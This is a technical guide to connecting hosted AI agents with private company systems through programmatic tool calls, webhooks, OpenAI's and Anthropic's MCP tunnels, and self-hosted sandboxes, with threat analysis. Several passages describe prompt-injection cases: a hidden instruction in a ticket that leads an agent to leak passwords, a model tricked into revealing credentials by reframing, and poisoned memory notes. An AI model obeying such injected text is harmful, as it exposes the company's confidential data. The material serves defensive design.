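An agent often writes a short program to do its work, and the program may need data that only the client can reach. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes how such a program can get the data without a route to the client:

1. The client sends its task to Anthropic's API with a list of functions the program may call, such as `query_database`.
2. Claude writes a Python program, which runs in a container on Anthropic's side.
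3. When the program calls `query_database`, it pauses. The API ends its response to the client with the name of the function, the arguments and the container's identifier.
4. The client runs the query itself and sends the rows in a new request with the same identifier.
5. The program continues from the line where it stopped.

The main purpose is to save money and time. For example, one program can look up 20 employees' expenses, check them against their budgets, and give the model only the names of those who overspent. On an internal benchmark with 75 tools, this method cut the input text that Anthropic bills for by about 38 percent, with no loss of accuracy. On another benchmark, where the agent made only one or two calls at a time, the method cost about 8 percent more.

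OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* works in much the same way with JavaScript. Each program runs in a fresh runtime that has no direct network access or general file system and cannot start other programs. The program can affect the outside world only through tools the client's developer has enabled. The client runs its own functions and never runs the code the model wrote.

The function is therefore the only limit on what a hostile program can do. Anthropic's example function accepts any SQL, the language of database queries. If the database login has write access, a program could use that function to delete every table. For the billing bug, the developer could instead offer `get_invoices(customer, month)`, with a read-only login and a limit of 200 rows per call. OpenAI advises checking the arguments and permissions of every call, even one from a hosted program, and requiring approval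 before high-impact actions. It also recommends that the model call tools directly, outside a program, when an action changes data or needs approval. A loop in a program can make hundreds of calls without returning any results to the model between them, and no user would read hundreds of approval windows.

Both services have an `allowed_callers` setting that specifies whether a program, the model or both may call a function. Anthropic's documentation describes the setting only as guidance for Claude, so a client that relies on the distinction should check the `caller` field on each request.

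Repeated calls are a risk here too. Anthropic's container stops waiting for a result after about four minutes and raises an error in the program, and Claude then typically tries again. If the client's function was just slow, it may complete both calls. OpenAI recommends functions that are safe to repeat. A time limit on the client's side would also help, if it actually stops the operation.

The technique works for programs that the model writes to call `query_database`, but not for an existing test suite, whose database driver opens a network connection instead.

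### Waiting for a job that takes hours

A container that waits four minutes is no use for a job that runs overnight. The simplest way to follow such a job is polling, in which the client requests the status at a fixed interval. A client that polls every 5 seconds sends 17,280 requests a day. The job is equally likely to finish at any moment between two checks, so the client detects completion 2.5 seconds late on average and 5 seconds late at worst, ignoring network delay. Polling twice as often halves the delay but doubles the number of requests. One client polling every 5 seconds is a trivial load, but a thousand send 200 requests a second, and nearly all of them return "still working".

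The alternatives reduce the number of requests, and each has a cost.

| Method | Who opens the connection | Requests in a day without news | Average delay | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polling every 5 seconds | Client | 17,280 | 2.5 seconds | Mostly wasted requests |
| Long polling, held for up to 60 seconds | Client | 1,440 | Close to zero | One open connection for each waiting client |
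| Subscribed stream | Client | 1, if it never breaks | Close to zero | Lost messages when the connection breaks |
| Webhook | Worker | None | Close to zero, if delivery succeeds | A receiver that the worker can reach |

With long polling, the server holds each request open until it has an update or a time limit passes. Many outbound tunnels fetch their work this way. With a subscribed stream, the client opens one connection and the server keeps sending updates over it. Neither method needs an incoming connection to the laptop, but company proxies often cut idle connections, and connections drop when the laptop sleeps.

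MCP's Tasks extension uses polling as its basic method. An earlier, experimental version had a call that blocked until the whole job finished. *SEP-2663* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) calls it a trap, because it forced clients and servers to maintain long-lived connections that many of them did not want. The client now checks on the task with `tasks/get`. The server suggests how often to check, which is every 5 seconds in the proposal's examples, and can change the interval as the job goes on, for instance to make checks less frequent when six hours of work remain.

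To get updates sooner, a client can also subscribe to a stream for particular tasks. Each message on the stream contains the same information that `tasks/get` would return at that moment, so if the connection breaks, the client can catch up by calling `tasks/get` once.

The running job can also request input. Its status changes to "input_required", the next poll returns the questions, and the client sends the answers with `tasks/update`. The client doesn't repeat the original tool call, so it doesn't risk starting the job twice. Several polls may return the same question before the user answers, so the client should use the question's identifier to avoid asking again. Chang and McCaffrey warn that the client's earlier approval of a task is no reason to give its questions extra trust.

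A task identifier can work like a password for the job's results, so servers must make it impossible to guess and check on every request that the caller has permission. Calling `tasks/cancel` may not stop the job, because the server has to acknowledge the request but may keep working. A client that no longer trusts a worker must therefore also revoke all of the worker's access.

### Webhooks and the addresses that callers supply

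With a webhook, the client doesn't have to ask for results, but the worker needs an address it can connect to. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol through which one agent hands tasks to another, supports polling, streams and webhooks (called push notifications in A2A). *A2A Streaming and Async Tasks for Long-Running Agent Workflows* recommends webhooks for mobile apps and for jobs of several hours, if the client has an HTTPS receiver. Under A2A's specification, the client sets up a webhook by registering a web address for the task, and can add a token and login details for the receiver to check.

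A webhook puts the worker at risk, because the caller chooses where the worker connects. Suppose a company runs an A2A agent inside its network and accepts tasks from outside. A caller registers `http://10.0.0.8/restart` as its webhook. The caller can't reach that address from the internet, but the agent's server can, and it sends a request there when the task finishes. If the machine at 10.0.0.8 accepts any request from inside the network, it restarts. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a program with network access send requests that its owner did not intend. A2A's guide to asynchronous operations warns against blindly trusting the addresses that clients provide. It adds that an attacker could register someone else's site for many tasks and use the agents to flood it with requests.

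Coding Crashkurse documents an A2A library that by default accepts only HTTPS addresses and blocks private address ranges before delivery. These defaults are sensible, but the address check can fail if the library looks up the domain name once to check it and again to connect. An attacker who controls the domain can return a public address for the first lookup and a private one for the second, which is called DNS rebinding. The sender should connect to the exact address it checked and refuse to follow redirects.

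Blocking private addresses does not protect a victim on the public internet. Svix, which sells webhook delivery, notes that A2A has no handshake to prove that the caller owns the address it supplies. An operator can add one by sending a random code to the address and holding back notifications until the receiver returns it. If there are only a few known partners, a simpler option is to agree on the receivers in advance and let callers choose only from that list.

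The receiver also needs protection, because anyone who discovers its address can send it a false notice. The token helps, but the safest receiver treats a notice only as a signal to ask the agent for the task's status over its own authenticated connection. A forged notice then causes only one unnecessary check.

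## Reaching a private tool server through an outbound tunnel

The billing agent has to search old tickets, so the company has put a tool server beside the tracker. If the company ran its own client, that client could do the searches and send back the results. But products such as ChatGPT and Claude call tool servers directly from the provider's computers, which can't reach an address inside the company's network or on a developer's laptop. An outbound tunnel lets them reach the tool server.

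### What the older options expose

The simplest option is to give the tool server a public address, but then anyone on the internet can find it, and many operators don't require a login. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026, four days after the company began scanning for them, and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Judging by their tool names, 27 of the services in the first count handled support tickets, and about 90 offered a tool such as `run_command`. One seemed to be a personal laptop, with a full command shell and clipboard access.

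Censys only read the servers' descriptions of their tools, while Wiz, a cloud security company, also called some tools. In Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, about 70 percent of exposed servers listed their tools to an anonymous caller, and about 42 percent returned real data. A search of one exposed issue tracker returned 47 critical results.

A working login prevents most of this. The usual choice is OAuth, the standard behind web pages that ask a user to sign in and grant a program limited access. The company can also accept connections only from the AI provider's address ranges. That keeps scanners out, but the company can't tell from the address which of the provider's customers is behind a request.

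Another option is a general tunnel service such as ngrok. A program on the private side connects out to ngrok, which forwards requests to it from a public address. ngrok's *TLS termination* explains that with an ordinary HTTPS address, ngrok decrypts each request on its own servers and encrypts it again before forwarding it. ngrok could therefore read the tickets. A company can avoid this by choosing a different type of endpoint and decrypting the traffic on its own side. The tool server still needs a login, because the tunnel doesn't establish who is calling.

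A virtual private network (VPN) or a peering connection joins two networks, so machines in one can address machines in the other. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, contrasts traditional VPNs, which give broad access, with newer systems that grant access to particular applications. SecurityWeek quotes CISA's warning that an attacker who exploits a VPN device may gain easy access across a large company network.

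Kurylenko (2026), in *Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public*, rejects all three options as "wrong defaults" and presents OpenAI's tunnel as the alternative. The article promotes OpenAI's own product and is a little unfair to VPNs, since a firewall rule can restrict one to a single address and port. But someone has to write and maintain that rule, whereas a tunnel to one tool server is limited to that server from the start.

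### How a request travels through OpenAI's tunnel

OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* relies on a program called `tunnel-client`, which the company runs on a machine that can already reach the tool server. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to find tickets about a failed invoice:

1. ChatGPT sends a tool request to an address that OpenAI hosts for the tunnel.
2. OpenAI adds the request to the tunnel's queue.
3. `tunnel-client` already has an HTTPS request for work open to `api.openai.com` on port 443. OpenAI answers it with the queued tool request.
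4. `tunnel-client` forwards the tool request to the server named in its own settings.
5. The tool server searches the tracker and replies to `tunnel-client`.
6. `tunnel-client` posts the reply to OpenAI, which passes it to ChatGPT.

The third step is long polling. Kurylenko says OpenAI chose it because company firewalls and proxies already handle outgoing HTTPS, and because the client can request only as much work as it can process.

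On a laptop, `tunnel-client` can start the tool server itself and communicate with it through standard input and output. A Go program can also run the client and the tool server in one process, according to OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel client* (2026). Either way, the tool server needs no port that web pages or other programs on the laptop could connect to. The ordinary `tunnel-client` program does serve a status page, by default on a loopback address. If the laptop goes to sleep, requests fail until the client reconnects.

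Each request must finish within 120 seconds, including time in the queue, and progress messages don't extend the deadline. A tool that waits for someone's approval could easily miss that deadline, so it should return its question in a reply instead. OpenAI also limits each tunnel to 1,000 waiting requests and each calling application to 600 requests a minute. These limits protect OpenAI's service more than the customer's data, since an application whose searches each return 20 tickets can still retrieve 12,000 tickets a minute.

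OpenAI's tunnel permissions are Read, Use and Manage. Creating or editing a tunnel requires Read and Manage, while running `tunnel-client` or attaching the tunnel to a ChatGPT app requires Read and Use. The client runs for long periods with an API key stored on its machine, so that key should have only Read and Use. OpenAI warns against giving the client an admin key, which can create and delete tunnels.

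An administrator then associates the tunnel with one or more organisations, which are OpenAI's accounts for developers, or with ChatGPT workspaces. If the billing team uses ChatGPT, the administrator must add its workspace. If a developer also wants to search tickets from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the administrator must add the organisation that Codex uses. Every addition lets more people call the same tool server. Association doesn't log anyone in to the tracker. OpenAI notes that `tunnel-client` passes along the authorisation header it receives, and the tool server has to check that header.

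The tunnel uses port 443, so a firewall that allows `api.openai.com` for ordinary use of OpenAI's models also allows the tunnel, unless the company decrypts outgoing traffic and checks it for the tunnel's web paths. Kurylenko considers it an advantage that developers can connect a laptop without waiting for a firewall change, but they could also create the tunnel under a personal OpenAI account, where the company's tunnel permissions don't apply.

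### Harpoon's list of permitted requests

Many private services have an ordinary HTTP interface but no MCP server. For these, `tunnel-client` includes Harpoon, a small MCP server that sends HTTP requests to targets the company has registered. Each target has a label, an address and a description:

```text
--harpoon.target="label=open-invoices,url=https://billing.example.corp/api/invoices/open,desc=List open invoices"
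```

The agent asks for `open-invoices` and can't substitute the address of the payroll system. The company also decides which HTTP methods the caller may use, and Harpoon limits headers, response sizes, waiting times and redirects. The redirect limit matters because an approved service could otherwise redirect the request to another internal address.

If the company permits only the GET method, which normally just reads data, the label above works as an allowlist of operations because it allows one operation on one address. A label for an endpoint that accepts any database query would allow everything the endpoint's database login can do. Even a GET request can change something, since some older systems restart a machine or delete a record in response to one. Someone therefore has to check what each address does before registering it.

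Harpoon refuses all requests when it has no targets. However, `tunnel-client` also uses Harpoon for OAuth sign-ins, and OpenAI's release notes mention filters for private hosts that the client may include automatically. The operator should therefore check the list of targets on the status page after starting the client.

### How a request travels through Anthropic's tunnel

The company's side of Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* consists of Cloudflare's connector, `cloudflared`, and Anthropic's proxy. Anthropic assigns the tunnel a domain, such as `abc123.tunnel.anthropic.com`, and the company chooses a name under it for each tool server. A search of the tracker then goes as follows:

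1. `cloudflared` connects out to Cloudflare's network on port 7844, identifies itself with a tunnel token, and keeps the connection open.
2. Claude sends a tool request to `tracker.abc123.tunnel.anthropic.com`. This leg uses mutual TLS, in which Anthropic and Cloudflare each prove their identity with a certificate.
3. Cloudflare passes the request over the open connection to `cloudflared`, which hands it to the proxy.
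4. The proxy decrypts the request, which the second layer of encryption, called inner TLS, has hidden from Cloudflare.
5. The proxy looks up the hostname in its list of routes, checks the tool server's network address, and forwards the request.
6. The reply returns along the same path.

At the outer layer, hostnames under `tunnel.anthropic.com` accept connections only from Claude, so the company's own staff can't open one in a browser.

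For the inner layer, the company creates a certificate authority, which is a key whose signature vouches for other certificates. It registers the matching certificate with Anthropic, which won't connect until it has one. The proxy must then present a certificate signed by that authority. Cloudflare still sees the connector's public address, a fingerprint of its host, the tunnel's subdomain, and the timing and volume of traffic.

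Neither layer logs users in to the tool server. Anthropic tells companies to require OAuth on that server, which also lets it distinguish between users. If the company's sign-in server is private too, Anthropic's systems may need a route to it through the tunnel. OpenAI's tunnel also doesn't automatically forward requests to a private sign-in server. A route added only for sign-ins still exposes another internal service, so it needs the same scrutiny as the route to the tracker.

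Two settings in the proxy limit where a request can go. `routes` connects each hostname to one internal server and port. `upstream.allowed_ips` lists the network addresses the proxy may connect to, and the proxy checks this list after looking up the server's name. According to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels reference*, the default is all three standard private ranges, which together contain 17,891,328 addresses. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security* advises using the smallest ranges that cover the tool servers and calls this setting the proxy's main defence against SSRF.

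A route covers everything on its port, because the proxy checks only the hostname and passes the rest of the web address through unchanged. If an administration page shares the port with the tracker tool, anyone who configures a connector in Claude can point it at that page, so the tool server should have its own port.

### The two tunnels compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the traffic | OpenAI and the company | Anthropic and the company; Cloudflare sees only connection details |
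| What limits the destination | The tool server set in `tunnel-client`, and Harpoon's registered targets | The proxy's `routes` and `allowed_ips` |
| What credential opens the tunnel | A runtime API key with Read and Use; a client certificate if required | A tunnel token; the proxy also needs a certificate and private key to decrypt requests |
| Outgoing port | 443 | 7844 |
| Availability in December 2026 | ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's developer interface, with tunnel permissions; not for public plugins | Research preview by request, with no uptime commitment; the Claude app requires an Enterprise plan |

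A company that already uses one provider's agent will normally have to use that provider's tunnel, but the differences between tunnels still affect how it sets one up. For example, a security team can restrict Anthropic's tunnel to one approved host by blocking port 7844 for all others, but can't restrict OpenAI's as easily. Anthropic's preview terms also make its tunnel a poor choice for work that can't be put on hold during an interruption.

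### What "outbound only" leaves open

With either tunnel, the server needs no public address, so scanners like those used by Censys and Wiz can't find it. But requests still come in over what Anthropic calls an "outbound-only" connection, so an attacker could reach the server without an open port by influencing those requests, stealing the tunnel's credential or taking over the provider.

#### An agent that follows injected instructions

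Suppose a customer files a ticket containing hidden instructions to search the tracker for passwords and post them in a public comment. The agent reads the ticket and obeys. Its requests come from the real provider through the tunnel and carry the user's own OAuth token, so they pass both layers of encryption and the login. `allowed_ips` doesn't block them because the tracker's tool server is the correct destination.

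The important limits here are on the tool server. If the server offers no tool for writing comments and its tracker login is read-only, the agent can't post anything to the tracker. The agent can still run the search, and it may be able to send the results elsewhere with another tool, such as one that fetches web pages. A session that reads confidential tickets should have no tool that can send data outside the company.

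Some tools are too unpredictable to expose. Wiz found tool servers that pass each request to a second language model with access to a command shell. One such model refused to show its cloud credentials when asked directly, but produced them when Wiz described the same action as a routine check. The tunnel can't make such a tool safe, because the second model's output determines which commands run.

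A flaw in the tool server can also expose more of the network. OSV's *CVE-2026-27826* (2026) describes one in a tool server for the issue tracker Jira and the company wiki Confluence. Before version 0.17.0, anyone who could reach the server could put a web address in a request header and make the server connect to it. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Atlassian package* reports that DNS rebinding defeated the fix.

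Injected instructions usually control a tool's arguments but not its headers, so this flaw would be easier to exploit for an attacker who could contact the server directly than for one working through the agent. If the same flaw were in an argument, injected instructions could exploit it through the agent. Anthropic's `allowed_ips` wouldn't help in either case, because it restricts the proxy's connections and the tool server makes the dangerous one. A firewall rule that lets the tool server connect only to the tracker would block that connection.

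#### A stolen tunnel credential

An attacker who steals an OpenAI runtime key and knows the tunnel's identifier can run another copy of `tunnel-client`. OpenAI supports several clients with the same key and identifier, each able to handle requests, so the attacker's copy would probably receive some of the company's requests. It could read the search terms and any user tokens sent with them, and return false results containing instructions for the agent. The copy connects to OpenAI, so it doesn't let the attacker into the company's network.

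The theft is worse if the key can also run OpenAI's models. The attacker could then name the tunnel in a request to the Responses API, OpenAI's interface for developers, and have a model call the company's tool server. The runtime key should therefore have only tunnel permissions. A tool server that requires its own login would still reject an attacker who had no user token.

Anthropic's tunnel splits this risk between two secrets, the tunnel token and the proxy's private key. Anyone with the token can run the tunnel, according to Cloudflare's *Tunnel tokens*, but without the private key they can't complete the inner TLS connection, so the requests they receive fail. Anthropic warns that an attacker with both secrets could impersonate the proxy and read requests, including OAuth tokens. Replacing the token doesn't close connections that are already open, so the company has to close those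 separately.

For the manual installation, Anthropic's *Deploy MCP tunnels with Docker Compose* makes the private key file readable by every account on the host so that the proxy, which runs as an unprivileged user, can open it. Making that user the owner of the file would be safer, because no other ordinary account would then need access. The company should also keep the certificate authority's private key on a different machine, since the manual installation needs it only to sign a new proxy certificate, every 90 days in Anthropic's example. An attacker who copied this key could keep signing new certificates until the company withdrew the authority.

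#### A compromised provider

Encryption doesn't protect the company from someone who controls the AI provider's systems, because the provider is one end of the encrypted connection. OpenAI and Anthropic both handle the requests in readable form. Such an attacker could read results, use the OAuth tokens that the provider holds for users, and send new requests through the tunnel.

Inner TLS protects requests against Cloudflare, but it may authenticate only the proxy. The proxy's certificate proves its identity to Anthropic, but Anthropic documents no certificate that proves its own identity to the proxy. If none exists, an attacker who took over Cloudflare's part of the tunnel could start a new inner connection and send requests to the tool server. A tool server that required OAuth would refuse them because the attacker wouldn't have the users' tokens, but one without a login would answer them.

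The company controls the destination even if the provider is compromised. The settings for `tunnel-client`, Harpoon and Anthropic's proxy are on the company's machines, and a tool request can't add a new target. This is the main advantage over a broad VPN connection, where the provider could try any address the network allowed.

This setup depends on the tunnel software working as described. OpenAI publishes the source code of `tunnel-client` so that customers can inspect it. Anthropic's installation guide specifies exact versions of both programs by their cryptographic fingerprints, so a new version doesn't run until the customer chooses it. A firewall around the tunnel host is a more independent safeguard. If the host can connect only to the tunnel service and the tool server, even a malicious update can't reach the rest of the network.

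### Exposing one read-only tracker tool

For the billing agent, the company can write a tool server with a single function. In this sketch, `tracker` stands for the library that connects to the company's ticket system:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def search_billing_tickets(text: str) -> list[dict]:
    """Search tickets in the billing project."""
    return tracker.search(
        project="BILLING",
        text=text[:200],
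        limit=20,
    )
```

The agent can choose the search text but not the project or the number of results. Fixing the project name isn't enough protection, because if the library builds its query by joining pieces of text, a search for `refund" OR project = "HR` might return personnel tickets. The server's login to the tracker should therefore have permission to read only the billing project, so that the tracker blocks access to other projects.

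Suppose the tool server is called `tracker-mcp.example.corp`, has the address 10.20.30.40, and listens on port 9000. The settings for Anthropic's proxy, adapted from the Docker guide, would be:

```yaml
listen_addr: ":8080"
log_level: info
tunnel_domain: abc123.tunnel.anthropic.com
tls:
  cert_file: /data/tls.crt
  key_file: /data/tls.key
routes:
  tracker: http://tracker-mcp.example.corp:9000
upstream:
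  allowed_ips:
    - 10.20.30.40/32
```

The number after the slash is how many of an address's 32 bits must match. With `/32`, all of them must, so the rule permits one address. With `10.0.0.0/8`, only the first eight bits must match. The other 24 can have any value, so the rule permits 2²⁴ (16,777,216) addresses.

The route already names a single server, so the two rules differ only if that name resolves to a different address. Suppose an attacker, or an administrator by mistake, changes the company's DNS record so that `tracker-mcp.example.corp` points to 10.50.0.7. Under the `/8` rule, the proxy accepts the new address and sends the agent's requests, along with the users' tokens, to any service listening on port 9000 there. Under the `/32` rule, the proxy refuses to connect and logs a failed address check.

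The narrow rule requires some maintenance. If the tool server moves to a new address, searches stop until someone updates the setting, so the server should have a fixed address. The list also applies to every route in the proxy. If the company later adds a second tool server, the proxy will accept either address for either name. An example in Anthropic's *Troubleshoot MCP tunnels* lists all the private ranges, including the whole `/8`, but Anthropic advises adding only the narrowest range that covers a legitimate address. It also warns against permitting all addresses or switching the check off, except in isolated tests.

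The remaining limits belong outside the proxy's settings:

- The tool server requires an OAuth login and checks that the user may read billing tickets.
- The tunnel host can connect to the tunnel service on port 7844, to 10.20.30.40 on port 9000, and to the company's DNS server. During installation and token changes it also needs `api.anthropic.com` on port 443.
- The tool server can connect to the tracker and to whatever it needs for checking logins.

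On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, Anthropic's installation package can create the rules for the tunnel's outgoing traffic. Anthropic notes that they work only if the cluster's network software supports them.

With OpenAI's tunnel, the company puts the same tool server's URL in the `--mcp-server-url` setting and registers no Harpoon targets of its own. OpenAI's guide describes no equivalent of `allowed_ips` for the tool server, so the host's firewall has to limit connections to the single address. `tunnel-client` does reject redirects from the tool server to a different site, which prevents users' tokens from being sent there.

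An agent following injected instructions can still read billing tickets through either tunnel, 20 per search. The tool server can reduce the loss by limiting how many searches each user can make. A limit of 50 a day would leave enough searches to investigate an ordinary bug, and the agent could take at most 1,000 tickets a day through one user's login.

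## Running an agent's commands on the user's side

A tunnel gives a hosted agent a few tools on the company's network, but some jobs have to run on a machine inside that network. For example, the billing agent might need to run a test suite that opens its own connections to a database too large to copy and uses a compiler licensed only for the company's computers. Anthropic can keep running the agent's loop while a machine inside the network runs the commands. Running commands is the most powerful callback on the billing agent's list, so the company has to limit what that machine contains and can reach.

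### How a command travels through the work queue

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running agents that a customer has configured. Commands normally run in Anthropic's cloud, but Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes how a customer can run them instead. The company creates an "environment", which acts as a queue at Anthropic, and starts a program called an environment worker on its own machine. Despite its name, the environment worker is on the client's side of the trust boundary, and the hosted agent sends it instructions. A run of the billing tests goes as follows:

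1. A developer starts a session, and Anthropic adds it to the environment's queue.
2. The environment worker, which regularly asks for work over outgoing HTTPS, claims the session.
3. The environment worker downloads the agent's skills (instructions and scripts for particular jobs) and any memory stores (notes that can outlast a session).
4. Claude, running at Anthropic, requests a tool call, such as the shell command `pytest tests/billing`.
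5. The environment worker runs the command and posts the output to Anthropic.
6. Claude reads the output and requests the next call, until it finishes the job.

As with the tunnels, the company opens no incoming port, but here the incoming requests are shell commands. If no environment worker is running, the session stays in the queue instead of failing, so a job that someone queued on Friday and forgot could start when a colleague switches the machine on.

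The simplest kind of environment worker is always on. By default, the version Anthropic documented in June 2026 waits up to 999 milliseconds for work before sending another request, which comes to about 86,000 requests a day when the queue is empty. This is a small load for one machine, but the machine has to keep running.

A company with only occasional jobs can use a webhook to start the environment worker when it's needed. Anthropic sends a signed message to the company's web address when a session starts. A handler there checks the signature and starts claiming work from the queue. This requires the company to provide an address that Anthropic can reach and to protect a signing key. A forged message could waste computing time but couldn't supply a command, because commands come from the queue.

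### What each credential permits

| Credential | What the holder can do | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment key | Claim sessions from one environment's queue and post results to them | With the program that claims sessions, in a secrets manager |
| Per-session secret | Serve one session and use its memory stores | In that session's sandbox |
| Claude API key | Create sessions, read queue statistics and stop work | On a separate administration machine |

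The environment worker never needs the API key, which is the most dangerous of the three. An attacker who has it can create a session for the environment and tell the agent what to run, and the company's machine will run it. Anthropic warns that an API key on the environment worker's host exposes an organisation-wide credential to the agent's commands. The company should guard this key as carefully as a login to the internal machine.

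A stolen environment key works much like a stolen tunnel key. The attacker can run a rival environment worker, read the sessions it claims and post false results, such as a report that all tests passed. If the attacker can post a prompt injection to a session that the company's own machine is serving, the agent may send that machine a harmful command.

The per-session secret lets a sandbox work without the environment key, but the June 2026 version of Anthropic's guide includes a script that copies the environment key into every sandbox. Agent Sandbox's *Self-Hosted Sandboxes*, a guide from a project for running agents on Kubernetes, also leaves the key in each sandbox. A company that has copied either design should pass each sandbox only its session's secret.

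### Three users and a stolen key

Suppose three developers, Amira, Ben and Chen, each start ten sessions a day. In one of Ben's sessions, the agent installs a malicious package that looks for credentials.

| Arrangement | What the package can find | Sessions at risk that day |
|---|---|---|
| One shared environment, with its key on the machine that runs commands | The shared environment key | Up to 30 |
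| One environment each, on separate machines | Ben's environment key | Up to 10 |
| One shared environment, with its key on a separate machine | The secret for this session | 1 |

In the shared arrangement, the attacker's environment worker competes with the real one and probably gets only some of the 30 sessions. The attacker can see the messages and tool calls in those sessions. The environment key alone doesn't give access to memory stores, but each session the attacker claims can come with its own secret that does. If the attacker adds false notes to a store that other sessions use, those notes may influence commands on the company's machines long after the theft.

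Anthropic's *Security model* suggests a separate workspace and environment for each trust boundary when untrusted code runs in the sandbox. This helps only if the machines or containers are separate too. If three environment workers run under one account on one machine, untrusted code run by one of them may be able to read all three keys. Sharing a writable memory store between developers would also weaken the separation.

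The third arrangement protects best against hostile code in a sandbox. A small program called a dispatcher holds the environment key and claims sessions, but it never runs the agent's commands. It starts a new sandbox for each session and gives it that session's secret. If someone steals the key from the dispatcher, all 30 sessions are at risk again, so developers who must not see each other's data should also have separate environments.

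Anthropic checks the environment key on every request, so revoking a stolen key stops the attacker's next call. If the company's own environment worker uses the same key, revoking it also stops the worker until someone installs a new key.

### What Anthropic secures and what the company secures

Anthropic protects the sessions and the queue, keeps its customers separate from each other, and limits what enters the agent's context. The company is responsible for the rest:

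| The company's job | Why Anthropic can't do it |
|---|---|
| Build and harden the sandbox image | Anthropic doesn't inspect the image and can't detect a malicious package in it |
| Restrict outgoing traffic | The company's network determines which hosts a command can reach |
| Store and replace the environment key | Anthropic may notice unusual activity but can't know that someone stole the key |
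| Isolate tools and sessions from each other | Anthropic's security boundary stops at the sandbox |
| Delete logs and leftover files | Anthropic doesn't control copies on the company's disks |

This is a reasonable division, but the company loses protections that come as standard in the cloud, and someone has to build equivalents on the company's hardware. For Claude Code sessions in its cloud, for example, Anthropic supplies a separate virtual machine, limits network access by default and keeps GitHub credentials outside the machine.

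The "read-only" setting on a memory store doesn't fully protect the copy in the sandbox. Claude's file-writing tools can't change it and Anthropic rejects any uploaded changes, but a shell command can still edit the copy, and later tool calls in the same session may read the edited version. To prevent this, the agent should have no shell and no custom tool that writes to the sandbox's files.

The company also has to know who can start a session. Claude Code has a similar feature called self-hosted environments, in which a program called a runner claims coding sessions from a queue. Anthropic warns that any member of the customer's Anthropic organisation can send a session to any of its environments. If the organisation connects an environment to Slack, everyone in the Slack workspace can also do this by default, including people without a Claude account. A runner's machine should therefore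 hold only data that all of these people may see.

### Choosing where the commands run

#### The user's account, a container or a virtual machine

In the quickest setup, the environment worker runs each command under the account that started the worker. On a laptop, that is usually the developer's own account, so this setup should not include a general shell.

It can still suit a job that only the laptop can do, such as installing a build on the attached test phone. Anthropic's Python library lets the developer replace the standard tools:

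```python
EnvironmentWorker(
    client,
    environment_id=environment_id,
    environment_key=environment_key,
    workdir="/srv/phone-tests",
    tools=lambda env: [install_test_build],
)
```

Here `install_test_build` stands for a function that takes a build number, fetches that build from the company's server, installs it on the phone and returns the log. The environment worker offers no shell, so the agent can't use the worker to run other commands on the laptop. The developer should also switch off the shell in the agent's settings. An environment worker claims a whole session, so the phone tests need a separate session and environment from work that needs a shell.

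A container gives commands their own file system but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host, so a kernel flaw could let a command escape. Agent Sandbox reduces this risk by running commands as an ordinary user, making the system files read-only and removing special privileges. It also recommends gVisor, software that handles many of a program's kernel requests itself. A dedicated virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes it a better default for installing strangers' packages near company systems. Containers inside it can separate the sessions.

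#### Which directories to mount

The billing sandbox needs a fresh copy of the repository and an output directory for that session. It doesn't need the developer's home directory or a folder that other sessions use.

Anthropic doesn't place files or GitHub repositories in self-hosted sandboxes. The person or program that starts a session can put a reference in its metadata, such as a commit number or a storage address, and a script on the company's side fetches the files. The script must check the reference against a list of permitted repositories and storage locations. Otherwise, anyone who can start a session could make the script fetch anything its login can read.

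Files that a session leaves behind are untrusted too. Anthropic's *Customize sessions in self-hosted environments* includes a script that saves unfinished work after a session ends. The script overrides several git settings because the session could have changed them to make git run a program with the script's privileges. Any scripts that run outside the session should also be read-only to it.

#### One session per sandbox or several

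Each session should have its own sandbox, which the company destroys afterwards. Sessions that run in one long-lived environment worker share a working directory, so hostile code in one session can alter files that the next one uses. The company also needs to destroy the container or virtual machine to end background programs, because when a Claude Code runner stops a session, it doesn't signal programs that are still running after their shell command exited.

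Agent Sandbox keeps a pool of sandboxes ready and assigns one in well under a second, so startup time is a weak argument for sharing them, though the company does pay for the idle ones. As a compromise, Claude Code's runner can serve several sessions but only accepts those from the first session's owner. This keeps Amira's code separate from Ben's, but a prompt injection in one of Ben's sessions can still affect his others. Sessions started from a shared Slack agent all count as having the same owner, even if different people wrote the messages.

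#### What the commands can reach

By default, self-hosted Claude Code sessions can run shell commands without asking anyone, so Anthropic describes the network boundary as the limit on what these commands can reach. For the billing tests, the firewall should block all outgoing traffic except to `api.anthropic.com`, the company's DNS server, the test database, and the git and package servers the job uses.

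On a rented cloud machine, the company should also block 169.254.169.254, the address where programs can get the machine's cloud credentials. Anthropic notes that firewall rules for the subnet don't intercept this traffic, so the company has to block it in the container.

The exception for `api.anthropic.com` could let a hostile command use an attacker's API key to upload files to the attacker's account, because a rule based on the hostname doesn't distinguish between accounts. A proxy that decrypts the traffic and accepts only the company's credentials could prevent this. Without such a proxy, the safest course is to keep sensitive files out of the sandbox.

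The commands also need suitable logins. With a self-hosted Claude Code environment, a script can verify who started a session and exchange that identity for short-lived credentials. If Ben can't access payroll data, neither can his session. The tracker's login should stay on the separate tool server. If the environment worker handled ticket searches itself, the tunnel would be unnecessary, but a shell command in the same sandbox might find the login and bypass the limit of 20 tickets per search.

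### What the company gains from self-hosting

Running commands on its own side mainly lets the company process data without sending all of it to Anthropic. If the billing tests read a million database rows and print only three error messages, only those messages leave the network, whereas remote queries would have sent out every row. The company also chooses the hardware and can use its existing monitoring and network rules.

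Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* overstates the protection by saying that files and repositories "don't leave" the customer's perimeter. If the agent prints a source file, the file's contents go to Anthropic as a tool result, and a long coding session may send much of the repository this way. Anthropic keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them. Managed Agents with a self-hosted sandbox doesn't qualify for Anthropic's zero-data-retention terms or for work under HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

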